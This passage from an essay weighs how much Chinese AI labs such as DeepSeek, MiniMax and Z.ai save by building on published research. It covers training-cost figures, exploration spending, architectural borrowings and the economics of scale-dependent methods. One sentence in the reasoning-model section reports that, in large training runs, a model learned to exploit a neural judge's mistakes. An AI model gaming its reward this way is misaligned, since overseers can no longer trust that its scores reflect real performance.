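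The researchers suspected that DeepSeek had left critical details out of its paper, and other teams had had similar trouble. DeepSeek may have withheld the details on purpose or thought them too routine to mention. Either way, a well-equipped team using the published method reached less than two-thirds of DeepSeek's score and had to do its own research to close the gap. The team then released its code and data so that later readers wouldn't have to repeat that work.

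The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the model's design and training settings in more detail than its training data. It gives the number of layers (61), the size of each component and the learning rate at every phase of training. It also says that the training text totaled 14.8 trillion tokens and that DeepSeek increased the proportion of mathematics and programming and added more languages, but it does not list the sources or the proportions. A rival could copy most of the design from the report but would have to assemble its own data.

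This pattern is common. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure and found them most secretive about training data, training compute, and how people use their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from new criteria and newly added companies, but Meta, Mistral and OpenAI each lost at least 14 points. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open-weight models, averaged only 30, so a company can evidently release a model while disclosing little about how to make another.

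### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

People who think catching up is cheap often cite the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for training V3, the model on which it built R1. Training took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, of which 2.664 million went to pre-training, 119,000 to extending the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 to post-training. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, DeepSeek calculated a total of $5.576 million. DeepSeek says this excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data".

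The same report later describes some of the work that the $5.6 million excludes. To test two design changes, DeepSeek trained eight trial models, four with about 16 billion parameters and four with about 229 billion. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. By that measure, the eight trials used about 11% as much computation as V3's pre-training, which would add almost $600,000 to the cost. The $5.6 million also excludes salaries and the cost of the R1 model that produced some of the reasoning V3 was trained on.

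The headline cost figures for other models cover different stages of training. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists $5.576 million for DeepSeek-V3 and $0.53 million for MiniMax-M1, a model from another Chinese company. The MiniMax-M1 figure covers only three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 chips and excludes the earlier pre-training on trillions of tokens. The Olmo team reported how long each stage took because it considered a single dollar figure less representative.

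Dividing DeepSeek's $5.6 million by OpenAI's research budget gives a misleadingly low imitation cost ratio, close to zero, because only OpenAI's figure includes exploration. A fair comparison needs both companies' spending on experiments, which few developers disclose.

### What three companies spent on exploration

MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) of Epoch AI used these disclosures to estimate how much of that spending went on final training runs. They matched a year of each company's spending to the models it released in a year that began one quarter later, because companies pay for a model's development before they release it.

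Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each final run from the number of arithmetic operations it required. They divided this by the number an H800 chip can perform in an hour, adjusted for the fraction of its capacity that training uses, and multiplied the resulting chip-hours by a rental price. They assumed that pre-training uses 15–35% of a chip's capacity and that an hour costs $1.50 to $3. A run of 10^24 operations would cost about $1.2 million at 35% and $1.50, but $5.6 million at 15% and $3. Because the range was so wide, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random and reported the median.

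The figure for OpenAI comes from an earlier estimate by Epoch AI, based on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. The $5 billion total is $3 billion for training compute plus about $2 billion for research compute, and the second amount depends on a guess about OpenAI's accounting. Final training runs account for roughly $500 million of the total. The largest uncertainty is GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI thinks was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days. With the same range of rental prices, that run could have cost from $130 million to $1.2 billion.

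At OpenAI's estimated proportions, a rival that skipped every experiment and did only the final run would pay less than a tenth of what OpenAI paid. No follower can skip them all, but one that learns a lot from the leaders should need fewer experiments for each dollar of final training, so final runs should take a larger share of its compute spending. If that share is s, the company spends (1 − s)/s on experiments for every dollar of final training. Comparing that amount with OpenAI's gives an implied saving.

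| Company | Research compute spending | Share on final runs | Exploration per $1 of final training | Implied saving compared with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 | n/a |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 | 64% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 | 24% |
| MiniMax, without video models in its final runs | $141 million | 12.2% | $7.20 | 24% |

Including the final runs, MiniMax spent 0.42 times as much in total per dollar of final training as OpenAI, and Z.ai spent 0.78 times as much. Mansfield's average imitation cost ratio of 0.65 falls between the two.

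The bottom row shows how much MiniMax's result depends on Hailuo, its family of video models. Denain and Wu had too little information to estimate the cost of the Hailuo 02 run precisely, so they put it between $5 million and $51 million. If the Hailuo models are left out of the final runs, MiniMax's apparent advantage over Z.ai disappears. But that calculation understates the advantage, because it still counts the experiments behind Hailuo as exploration. Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue in 2025. If it also used a third of the research compute, the share for the remaining models would be about 18% and the saving about 52%.

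The margins of error are wide enough to change the conclusion. Denain and Wu give a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5% for MiniMax's final-training share without Hailuo. For each dollar of final training, MiniMax did 65% less exploration than OpenAI at the top of that range, but 55% more at the bottom, which would mean it saved nothing. Both comparisons treat OpenAI's 9.6% share as exact, although it is also uncertain.

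The underlying figures are also uncertain. Denain and Wu put MiniMax's research compute at $141 million for a full year that includes the first nine months of 2025, but Epoch AI's separate breakdown of the same companies' finances puts it at $142 million for those nine months. If the full-year total was higher, the share spent on final runs was lower and so was the saving. Z.ai's figure covers fees to outside computing providers but not hardware the company owned, so it may have spent more on exploration than the table shows. Denain and Wu also give two ranges for how efficiently reinforcement learning uses chips, 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. The lower range would make final runs more expensive.

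OpenAI's figure is also getting old. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t* cites a projection that the company's spending on research compute would rise to about $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI then committed to spending about $50 billion on compute of all kinds in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. OpenAI may now divide its spending quite differently between experiments and final runs.

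### Is OpenAI the right comparison?

The savings in the table are based on the assumption that a company working alone would need the same exploration per dollar of final training as OpenAI did. But the cost of exploration doesn't always rise in proportion to the size of the final run, because some discoveries cost about the same to make whether the company then trains a small model or a large one. A small company that had to make those discoveries alone would spend far more on exploration, relative to its final runs, than OpenAI does.

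OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on exploration, Z.ai $190 million and MiniMax $110 million. If either Chinese company would have needed a tenth of OpenAI's spending, or about $450 million, to reach the same methods without help, Z.ai's saving would be 58% and MiniMax's 76%. The tenth is only an illustration, but it shows that the percentages in the table could be much too low.

These figures could also be too high. OpenAI can afford to investigate ideas unrelated to its next release, and a poorer company might drop such projects even if it learned nothing from anyone. Its lower spending would then look like a saving from imitation when it only reflected a smaller budget. The "exploration" in these figures also includes generating artificial training data, which a company may have to do even if it knows others' methods well.

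If DeepSeek's $5.6 million final run took between 9.6% and 22.6% of its compute spending, as final runs did at the three companies, the research compute behind V3 would have cost between $25 million and $58 million. DeepSeek may have differed from all three, but its own report shows that the true figure was above $5.6 million.

### How much of the saving comes from papers?

None of these calculations isolates the effect of publication. Denain and Wu acknowledge that a company can save on experiments by using knowledge from any source, not only papers. MiniMax's higher share on final runs is consistent with learning a great deal from papers, but also with relying on distillation, which Anthropic accuses it of doing on a large scale.

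The comparison with OpenAI also misses any saving that leader and follower share, such as not having to invent the transformer. Suppose that without published research OpenAI would have spent $20 on exploration for each dollar of final training and Z.ai would have spent $15, and that papers cut both amounts in half. Z.ai would have saved $7.50 per dollar of final training, but the table would not show it, because Z.ai's spending relative to OpenAI's would be the same as before. Papers could therefore save everyone a lot of money even if they help followers only slightly more or less than leaders, a difference that affects who gains ground.

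Original research by followers shifts the estimates in the opposite direction. MiniMax developed a reinforcement learning method called CISPO, which the researchers who built ScaleRL adopted in their recipe. The experiments behind such a method count as exploration, so they lower the share of MiniMax's spending that went on final runs. A follower that copies cheaply and spends the savings on new ideas can therefore spend the same share on final runs as one that copies badly and has to repeat other companies' experiments.

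Epoch AI concludes from the two Chinese companies' spending that learning from others has not been enough to remove the cost of experiments. Their total spending supports this, but their accounts do not show how much of it went on imitation, that is, repeating known results, rather than on looking for new ones.

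## What did Chinese labs take from Western publications?

Developers generally cite the work they build on, and DeepSeek's technical reports are unusually detailed. The company based almost every main part of its models on earlier publications, most of them Western, but changed most of what it took.

| Part | Earlier publication | What DeepSeek changed | Result of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Google, 2017 | Compressed the data that attention keeps in memory | Under 2% as much data per token |
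| Mixture of experts | Google, 2017 and 2020 | Used many small experts and kept some always active | Matched Google's design with about a third less expert computation |
| Scaling laws | OpenAI, 2020; DeepMind, 2022 | Fitted new formulas to its own data | Settings within 1% of the best loss |
| Optimizer | AdamW (University of Freiburg, 2017); Muon (Keller Jordan and others, 2024) | Kept AdamW; later applied Muon to each attention head separately | Better results than ordinary Muon |
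| Multi-token prediction | Meta, 2024 | Predicted the extra token in sequence, not in parallel | Unknown, because DeepSeek tested only the whole method |
| Reinforcement learning | OpenAI, 2017 | Removed one of the networks that training required | Less memory and computation |

Some of these ideas came at least partly from China. Meta's researchers cite a 2020 paper on multi-token prediction by Qi and colleagues, several of whom worked in China. DeepSeek's models also track word order with rotary position embedding, which a team in Shenzhen published in 2021 and Meta used in Llama.

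### Inside DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is a good model to study because DeepSeek tested several of its changes separately. It is a transformer with 61 layers. In nearly every layer, a token first goes through an attention step, which gathers information from other tokens, and then through a few small networks called experts, which process the result.

DeepSeek departed furthest from the published design in the attention step. A standard transformer runs many attention calculations in parallel, each called a head. Each head computes two lists of numbers for every token: a key, which determines how relevant the token is to others, and a value, which is the information passed to them. The model must keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory while it generates text. V3 has 128 heads, with 128 numbers in each key and each value, so a standard design would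 store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. At two bytes per number, a text of 128,000 tokens would take up about 512 gigabytes across all layers, more than six times the memory of an H800 chip.

DeepSeek's alternative, multi-head latent attention, compresses all of a token's keys and values into one list of 512 numbers and stores another 64 to record the token's position. The total, 576, is under 2% of 32,768, and the same long text now needs about 9 gigabytes. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the model performs about as well as it would with standard attention. ChinaTalk's translated interview gives a smaller saving, with memory use at 5–13% of the usual amount, which would fit a comparison with models that have fewer heads. DeepSeek started from other people's research but still had to pay for its own development. Liang said in the interview that one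 researcher had the idea after reviewing how attention designs were evolving, and that a team then spent months getting it to work.

Academics proposed mixtures of experts in 1991, and Google researchers applied them to large language models in 2017 and again in 2020, with a design called GShard. In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) argued that when a model has only 8 or 16 experts, each expert has to cover many unrelated subjects. They split every expert into smaller ones and activated more of them at once, for the same total computation. Choosing 2 experts out of 16 allows 120 combinations, while splitting each expert into four and choosing 8 out of 64 allows about 4.4 billion. They also kept some experts active for every token, to hold knowledge that all tokens need, and credit the prototype of that idea to Rajbhandari and colleagues (2022).

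A small model built this way matched a GShard model that used 1.5 times as much expert computation. A larger one matched Meta's Llama 2 7B with about 40% of the computation. The comparison with GShard is better evidence of what DeepSeek added, because Llama 2 has no separate experts, so the saving over it includes the benefit of Google's original idea.

DeepSeek-V3 has 256 small experts in most layers, plus one that is always active. For each token, it scores the 256 and uses the eight with the highest scores. Models of this kind tend to send most tokens to a few experts, which leaves the others poorly trained. Google's papers describe the usual remedy, which is to add a penalty for uneven use to the quantity that training minimizes, but too large a penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek replaced most of the penalty with a running correction to the scores. After each training step, it lowered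 an expert's score by 0.001 if the expert had received too many tokens and raised it by the same amount if the expert had received too few.

Suppose two experts have scores of 0.60 and 0.58 for the last of the eight places. If the first is overloaded at every step and the second is not short of tokens, the first expert's corrected score falls to 0.579 after 21 steps, and the token goes to the second. The correction affects only which experts process the token, and the original scores still determine the weight of each expert's output.

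DeepSeek tested this on a trial model with 229 billion parameters. The score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, rose from 40.2 to 46.3, while the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 68.3 to 67.2. Most other scores improved. A further experiment suggests that the gain came from balancing use over a whole batch of texts, as the correction does, rather than within each text, as the penalty in the comparison models did. When DeepSeek applied a penalty to whole batches, a model with 1 billion parameters reached the same loss as with the correction (2.253, compared with 2.258 for the text-by-text penalty). So a developer could apparently have had the same gain by applying the older kind of penalty to whole batches.

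V3's training objective came from Meta. In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict several future tokens at once, with a separate output for each. Their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved 12% more HumanEval problems than a model of the same size trained to predict one token at a time, though their smallest models did worse with the method. The paper appeared in April 2024, and within eight months DeepSeek had used the idea in V3, which is about 50 times as large as Meta's 13-billion-parameter model.

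DeepSeek changed Meta's multi-token prediction method so that V3 learns to predict one extra token and takes the token before it into account. On the 229-billion-parameter trial model, training with the extra token raised the HumanEval score to 53.7, from 44.5 without it. The test did not compare DeepSeek's version with Meta's, so the whole improvement may be due to Meta's idea.

DeepSeek also did most of V3's calculations with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. Other researchers had already published 8-bit formats and ways to train with them, but few had used them successfully to train large language models, because a handful of extreme values can ruin the accuracy of all the numbers that share a scale with them. DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale, so an extreme value affects only the numbers in its group. It also found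 that H800 chips add up long sums too imprecisely in this format, with errors of nearly 2% in one test. It got around this by moving the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 terms. In trial runs, the loss stayed within 0.25% of what 16-bit training gave. The engineering was new but built on published ideas, and much of it dealt with the limits of one chip.

DeepSeek used some published methods largely unchanged, including AdamW, which adjusts a model's parameters after each training step, and YaRN, which extends the length of text a model can handle.

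Meta could read all the same papers as DeepSeek, so its Llama 3.1 405B is a useful comparison. Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3 uses, yet V3's base model scored higher on most of DeepSeek's tests, though the two companies used different training data and DeepSeek ran the tests itself. Papers that were available to both companies cannot explain why V3 did better with so much less computation per token. They do explain how DeepSeek, founded only in 2023, could build a competitive model at all, because without them it would have had no transformer or mixture-of-experts design to modify.

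Most of what DeepSeek borrowed for V3 was also old. Multi-token prediction is the only part of V3 in the table that dates from after the company was founded. If Western labs had stopped publishing in 2023, DeepSeek would have missed one useful training objective and some engineering ideas, but it could still have built V3 on the same foundations.

### Scaling laws and reinforcement learning

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how a model's error falls as its size and training data grow. OpenAI published such laws in 2020, and DeepMind revised them in its Chinchilla study. DeepSeek repeated this work before training its first large model, DeepSeek LLM, and published its own formulas in January 2024. It found that the better the quality of the training text, the more of the computation should go to a larger model rather than to more text.

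That finding limits what a follower can get from someone else's scaling law. A formula fitted to DeepMind's data could lead a developer with different data to choose the wrong model size. DeepSeek therefore took the method, with the assurance that it worked, but had to run its own experiments to get the numbers.

In reinforcement learning, DeepSeek started from proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which OpenAI researchers published in 2017 and later used to train language models to follow instructions. PPO needs a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. Training then reinforces whatever does better than expected. DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to avoid the cost of that second network. It uses the average reward for a group of answers to the same question as the estimate instead. If answer i receives reward rᵢ,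 its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model answers a question 16 times, and the 4 correct answers receive a reward of 1 and the others 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58, so training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

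DeepSeek then applied GRPO to V3's base model, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Reinforcement learning in general probably accounts for most of the gain, because DeepSeek also reports that carefully tuned PPO comes close to GRPO. GRPO mainly made the training easier to set up and let it run with less compute.

No Western paper gave DeepSeek the full method for building a reasoning model, since OpenAI had kept secret how o1 was trained. Google researchers had shown in 2022 that language models solve more problems when prompted to write out their steps. DeepSeek had to work out how to train a model to do this well on its own. It found that the model could learn from rewards for correct answers and proper formatting, without human examples of reasoning. It didn't use another neural network to judge the answers, because in large training runs the model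 learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. The first version, R1-Zero, mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read, so DeepSeek began R1's training with thousands of readable examples and added a reward for keeping to one language.

### Chinese labs now borrow from one another

DeepSeek kept the transformer, small experts and multi-token prediction in its next generation of models. The changes it describes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) draw on newer work, much of it Chinese. One change is to the residual connection, which adds each layer's output to a running signal that passes through the whole model. Researchers at ByteDance had proposed hyper-connections, which widen this signal into several parallel streams and let the model learn how to mix them. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers. If each layer strengthened the signal by 5%, the signal would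 be almost 19 times as strong after 60 layers.

DeepSeek solved this by restricting how the streams can mix. It arranged the mixing weights in a square table, allowed no negative numbers, and made every row and column add up to 1. Mixing can then redistribute the signal among the streams but cannot amplify it, however many layers there are.

DeepSeek also replaced AdamW with Muon for most of V4's parameters. AdamW adjusts each parameter based on its own recent history. Muon treats a layer's parameters as a grid and evens out the adjustment so that a few strong patterns don't dominate it, and it needs less memory. DeepSeek cites both the 2024 blog post in which Keller Jordan and collaborators described Muon and a 2025 paper on using it for large language models by researchers at Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models.

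Training with Muon can make some of the numbers inside the attention step grow too large. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a remedy called QK-Clip, which scales down the weights of any attention head whose numbers pass a set limit. Its developers took QK-Clip from MuonClip, a version of Muon that Moonshot had used to train Kimi K2. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek applied Muon to each attention head separately because different heads behave differently. The paper notes that two Chinese rivals had also found this to work, Z.ai in GLM-5 and Moonshot in the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3.

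Other Chinese companies have borrowed from DeepSeek. Alibaba followed Dai and colleagues in using small experts for Qwen3 in 2025, and Moonshot used latent attention in Kimi K2, whose design closely resembles V3's. These companies are all followers, and they now learn from one another's papers much as they learned from Western ones. That exchange would continue even if Western labs stopped publishing.

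DeepSeek still draws on Western publications. V4's developers combined several specialized models into one through on-policy distillation, in which a model produces its own answers and learns from how its teachers would have rated each step. One of the two works they cite for this method is a 2025 blog post from Thinking Machines Lab, an American startup. Muon also reached DeepSeek through a blog post, so a policy aimed at the largest labs' research papers would not have covered either idea.

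Together, these changes saved a lot of computation. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the attention memory that V3.2, an earlier DeepSeek model, required. Even so, DeepSeek estimated from reasoning test scores that V4 was about three to six months behind the best models.

### Did Chinese research follow American topics?

In *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?*, Min, Zhao and colleagues (2023) looked for signs that Chinese AI research as a whole had imitated American research, which the record of a few companies cannot show. They used a database of computer science publications to collect 712,878 AI papers from 2000 to 2019. To measure imitation, they compared the papers whose authors were all in China with those whose authors were all in the United States.

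Min and colleagues listed the keywords attached to each country's papers in each year. They measured the similarity of two lists by dividing the number of keywords in both by the number in either. If each country used 1,000 keywords and 600 were the same, there would be 1,400 different keywords in all, and the similarity would be 600/1,400, or 43%. For every American year, they looked for the Chinese year with the most similar list. The lag is the number of years between the two. For example, the Chinese list most similar to the American list from 2007 was from 2016, so the lag for 2007 is nine years.

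| American papers from | Lag until the most similar Chinese year | Longest lag the data could show |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2009 (average) | 5.6 years | 10–19 years |
| 2007 | 9 years | 12 years |
| 2010 | 5 years | 9 years |
| 2015 | 1 year | 4 years |
| 2018 | 0 years | 1 year |

Min and colleagues conclude that China had closed the gap in research topics by 2018 and might be starting on an independent course. But the data stop in 2019, which limits the lag they could have found for each year (right-hand column). For 2018, they could not have found a lag of two years or more. The lags for 2010 and 2015 are well below the maximum, so the decline is probably real, but it is unclear exactly when the lag disappeared.

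The measure also depends on how much each country publishes. If American papers used 1,000 keywords and Chinese papers used only 400, the similarity would be 40% even if all 400 also appeared in the American papers. China published fewer AI papers than the United States until 2014. An early American year may therefore have matched a much later Chinese year partly because China was by then publishing enough papers to cover as many topics.

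In *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China*, Ish, Lohn and Curriden (2019) avoid this problem by comparing each topic's share of a country's papers. They searched a database of abstracts up to 2018 for AI terms. They then added up the differences between the two countries' shares and halved the total, so 0 means identical shares and 1 means no topics in common. In the 2000s, China's mix of topics was more like the American mix of the 1990s than the American mix of the 2000s. After about 2010, the two countries' mixes were closely aligned.

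Both studies find that China followed and then caught up, but they disagree by several years about when. The size of China's output may have lengthened the lag that Min and colleagues measured. Ish and colleagues searched for broad terms, such as "neural network" and "reinforcement learning", and two countries' research will match on broad subjects before it matches on details. They also missed most research written in Chinese. Their search for "machine learning" found 4,365 papers from China, while a search for the Chinese term in a Chinese database returned 10,733.

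Neither study can show that anyone copied a method. Researchers in both countries may take up a topic because of a discovery in a third country or because faster chips made an old idea practical. Even when Chinese researchers did follow American ones, they could have learned from colleagues who had studied abroad. Min and colleagues attribute China's rapid progress to open papers and algorithms, returning researchers, government investment and loosely protected data, but their figures do not separate these influences.

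China caught up in what it studied well before it caught up in influence. Min and colleagues counted how many of each country's papers were among the most-cited fifth in the field, and divided by the number expected if citations were spread evenly. Papers written only in the United States almost always scored above 1.5, while papers written only in China rose from about 0.5 to nearly 1. The data come from before large language models dominated the field, and most of the papers had nothing to do with building one.

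### Why DeepSeek wanted to do original work

Liang described Chinese companies as followers in an interview in July 2024, two months after DeepSeek released V2, the model that introduced latent attention. He said that people often described Chinese AI as a year or two behind the United States, but that "the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation". He thought that China would remain a follower unless this changed, and that some exploration was therefore unavoidable.

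He attributed the habit of following to a lack of confidence and of knowledge about how to organize talented people for original work, rather than to a lack of money. Borrowing had suited China's earlier circumstances, he said, but companies such as ByteDance and Tencent now earned large profits by world standards. An unnamed researcher quoted with the interview made a similar point about latent attention, saying that hardly anyone had successfully modified the attention design since its invention and that most companies would have rejected the idea before anyone tried it.

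Liang also had a practical reason not to copy the design of Llama. He estimated that it was two generations behind the best international work in training efficiency and running costs, and a company that copied it would inherit those weaknesses. He thought copying was sensible for a company that wanted to launch applications quickly, but DeepSeek wanted to build more capable models with limited resources. He said that its problem was restrictions on advanced chips and had never been money. On this account, what the leaders had released was good enough for building products but too old for competing at the frontier.

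When the interviewer asked whether rivals would quickly copy latent attention, Liang replied that secrecy gives only temporary protection and that even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. He saw DeepSeek's lasting advantage as its team, which accumulated know-how by doing the work. Mansfield had found that imitators could not easily obtain this kind of knowledge.

Liang had an interest in presenting DeepSeek as more original than its Chinese rivals. The technical record supports him on latent attention and small experts, although both modify designs that Google published. He said V2 would have been quite ordinary among the innovations that appear in the United States every day. He thought Silicon Valley was surprised because the contribution came from a Chinese company.

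## Does the same paper help the follower more than the leader?

Meta, OpenAI and Google can read every paper that DeepSeek can, so a published method narrows the gap between leader and follower only if it raises the follower's algorithmic efficiency by a larger factor than the leader's. The gap here is the ratio of their effective compute, which is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A ratio of ten to one is realistic, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI.

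The table starts from a tenfold gap and adds one of three imaginary methods.

| Method | Leader's gain | Follower's gain | Gap if only the leader has it | Gap if both have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps both equally | 3 times | 3 times | 30 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| Helps large developers more | 6 times | 3 times | 60 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| Helps small developers more | 2 times | 3 times | 20 to 1 | about 7 to 1 |

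The last column also applies when a university invents and publishes the method. In that case, only a method that suits small developers supports the critics' argument.

Their case is strongest when the leader already uses the method in private, because publishing any of the three methods then cuts the gap to a third of its size. If the method helps large developers more, publishing it leaves the follower further behind than before anyone invented it (20 to 1 instead of 10 to 1), but much closer than if the leader had kept it secret (20 to 1 instead of 60 to 1). Two people can therefore agree on every fact about such a method and still disagree about publishing it, because they are making different comparisons.

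The comparison with secrecy also depends on how long the secret would last. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team that knew only the outline of the design had built a rival, RoseTTAFold. It scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. DeepMind published its full method on the day RoseTTAFold appeared, so the team had done most of the work without it.

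### Does knowledge flow only one way?

Some models of an AI race build in the critics' view. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the follower's progress comes from its own research and from what it absorbs from the leader:

follower's progress = own research + δ × (leader's level − follower's level)

This is close to Nelson and Phelps's equation with the follower's own research added and δ in place of φ. The scenario assumes that the leader absorbs nothing from the follower, even if the follower overtakes it.

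Epoch AI thinks leaders and followers learn from each other, and doubts that spillovers favor followers enough to offset a tenfold gap. It cites an economic estimate that a firm's market value rises by 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology increase their research spending by 10%. If the same relationship held for a tenfold increase in that spending, the firm's value would rise by 60–100%, far less than tenfold.

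Epoch AI admits that the estimate is not directly comparable, and it fits this question poorly. Market value reflects expected profits, which may barely change when a firm and its rivals all become more efficient. The estimate also describes an average firm, while the dispute is about the difference between leaders and followers. And it measures what happens when others do more research, not when they publish more of the research they already do.

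A rival's research produces knowledge that a firm can use, but also better products that take the firm's customers. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separated these two effects by measuring how close firms were in technology, based on whether they patented in the same fields, and in markets, based on whether they sold in the same industries. *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019) repeated the analysis with American data up to 2015. It found that firms gained from research by firms close to them in technology and lost, by a smaller amount, from research by their competitors. The estimated return on research was 58% for society and 14% for the firm that paid for it.

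AI leaders and followers are neighbors in both senses, so we can't tell from these averages which effect is larger for them. Bloom and colleagues also found that research by smaller firms benefits others less, because they tend to work in technological niches. That would favor the critics if it applied to AI, but DeepSeek and Moonshot work on much the same kind of model as OpenAI.

### Methods that work better at larger scale

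Experiments can show whether real methods favor large developers. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small transformer, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements, including the switch to the transformer itself, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Including other studies' estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brought the total to about 76.

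The researchers found much of the missing progress when they varied the amount of compute. They trained transformers and LSTMs, the kind of network that transformers replaced, at sizes up to 29 million parameters. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The transformer's advantage is therefore a scale-dependent gain, meaning it grows with the compute used.

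Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the training budgets of 2023 and estimate a 352-fold gain from the transformer. Chinchilla's method for balancing model size and data added a factor of 3.7. Both gains are greater in larger training runs. Together they account for 88% of the total 3,360-fold gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. For a developer with a tiny budget of 10^16 operations, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

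They fitted a curve of the form L = 1.9 + A × C^(−α) to each design, where L is the loss, C is the compute in operations, and 1.9 is the loss that no model can avoid. For LSTMs, A is 39.7 and α is 0.067. For transformers, A is 86.2 and α is 0.093, so the loss falls faster as compute grows. A transformer trained with compute C matches an LSTM whose compute is proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. If the transformer's compute grows tenfold, the LSTM's must therefore grow by a factor of 10^1.39, or about 24, to match it.

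The next table applies these curves to a leader with 10^23 operations and a follower with 10^22.

| Leader's advantage | Both use LSTMs | Both use transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Measured in LSTM compute | 10 times | 24 times |
| Measured in transformer compute | 5 times | 10 times |
| Avoidable loss (above 1.9) | 14% lower | 19% lower |
| Difference in loss | 0.19 | 0.15 |

The switch helped the leader more in compute and in the share of avoidable loss. The absolute difference in loss shrank because both models had moved closer to the floor of 1.9. All these figures are extrapolations far beyond the experiments. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the total gain, originally 3,360, ranged from 485 to 35,860.

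Most later improvements to the transformer helped leaders and followers more equally. A version without several of them had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern version's, so publishing those improvements would have left a tenfold gap roughly as it was. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes methods whose benefits depend more on scale. Gundlach and colleagues had assumed that mixtures of experts double efficiency at any scale, but two studies that Forethought cites found larger gains that grew with compute. Another study found that filtering the training data helps small runs and eventually harms large ones, so a good paper on filtering might help a follower more than a leader. The evidence on reinforcement learning is unclear, though Forethought suspects that, like mixtures of experts, it works better at scale.

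*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A rises from 10 to 100, the capability of a leader with 100 units of compute rises from 1,000 to 10,000, while that of a follower with 10 units stays at 100 because it has too little compute to use the better algorithms. The paper also suggests that researchers may have found so many methods that suit large runs because their own runs were getting larger. If so, researchers short of compute might have found different methods.

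When an invention's gains grow with scale, the critics' argument is weaker for outside inventions but stronger for a leader's own secrets. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching to the transformer was equivalent to multiplying compute by about 77 at 2017 training budgets and by 352 at 2023 budgets. If Google had kept it secret and nobody else had discovered it, Google's advantage would have grown every year. But the secret would also have become harder to keep. Forethought points out that at today's scale even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin, so other researchers would probably have noticed.

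A follower may also depend on publication to learn that a scale-dependent method exists. Gundlach and colleagues note that such a method can look unimpressive in a small experiment, so a developer with little compute might test it and drop it. A paper that reports results from a large run gives that developer evidence it lacked the compute to produce itself.

### How a capability spreads while the lead remains

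*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of better methods and cheaper chips. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that every developer gets better results from the same budget, so the leader can reach capabilities that nobody had before.

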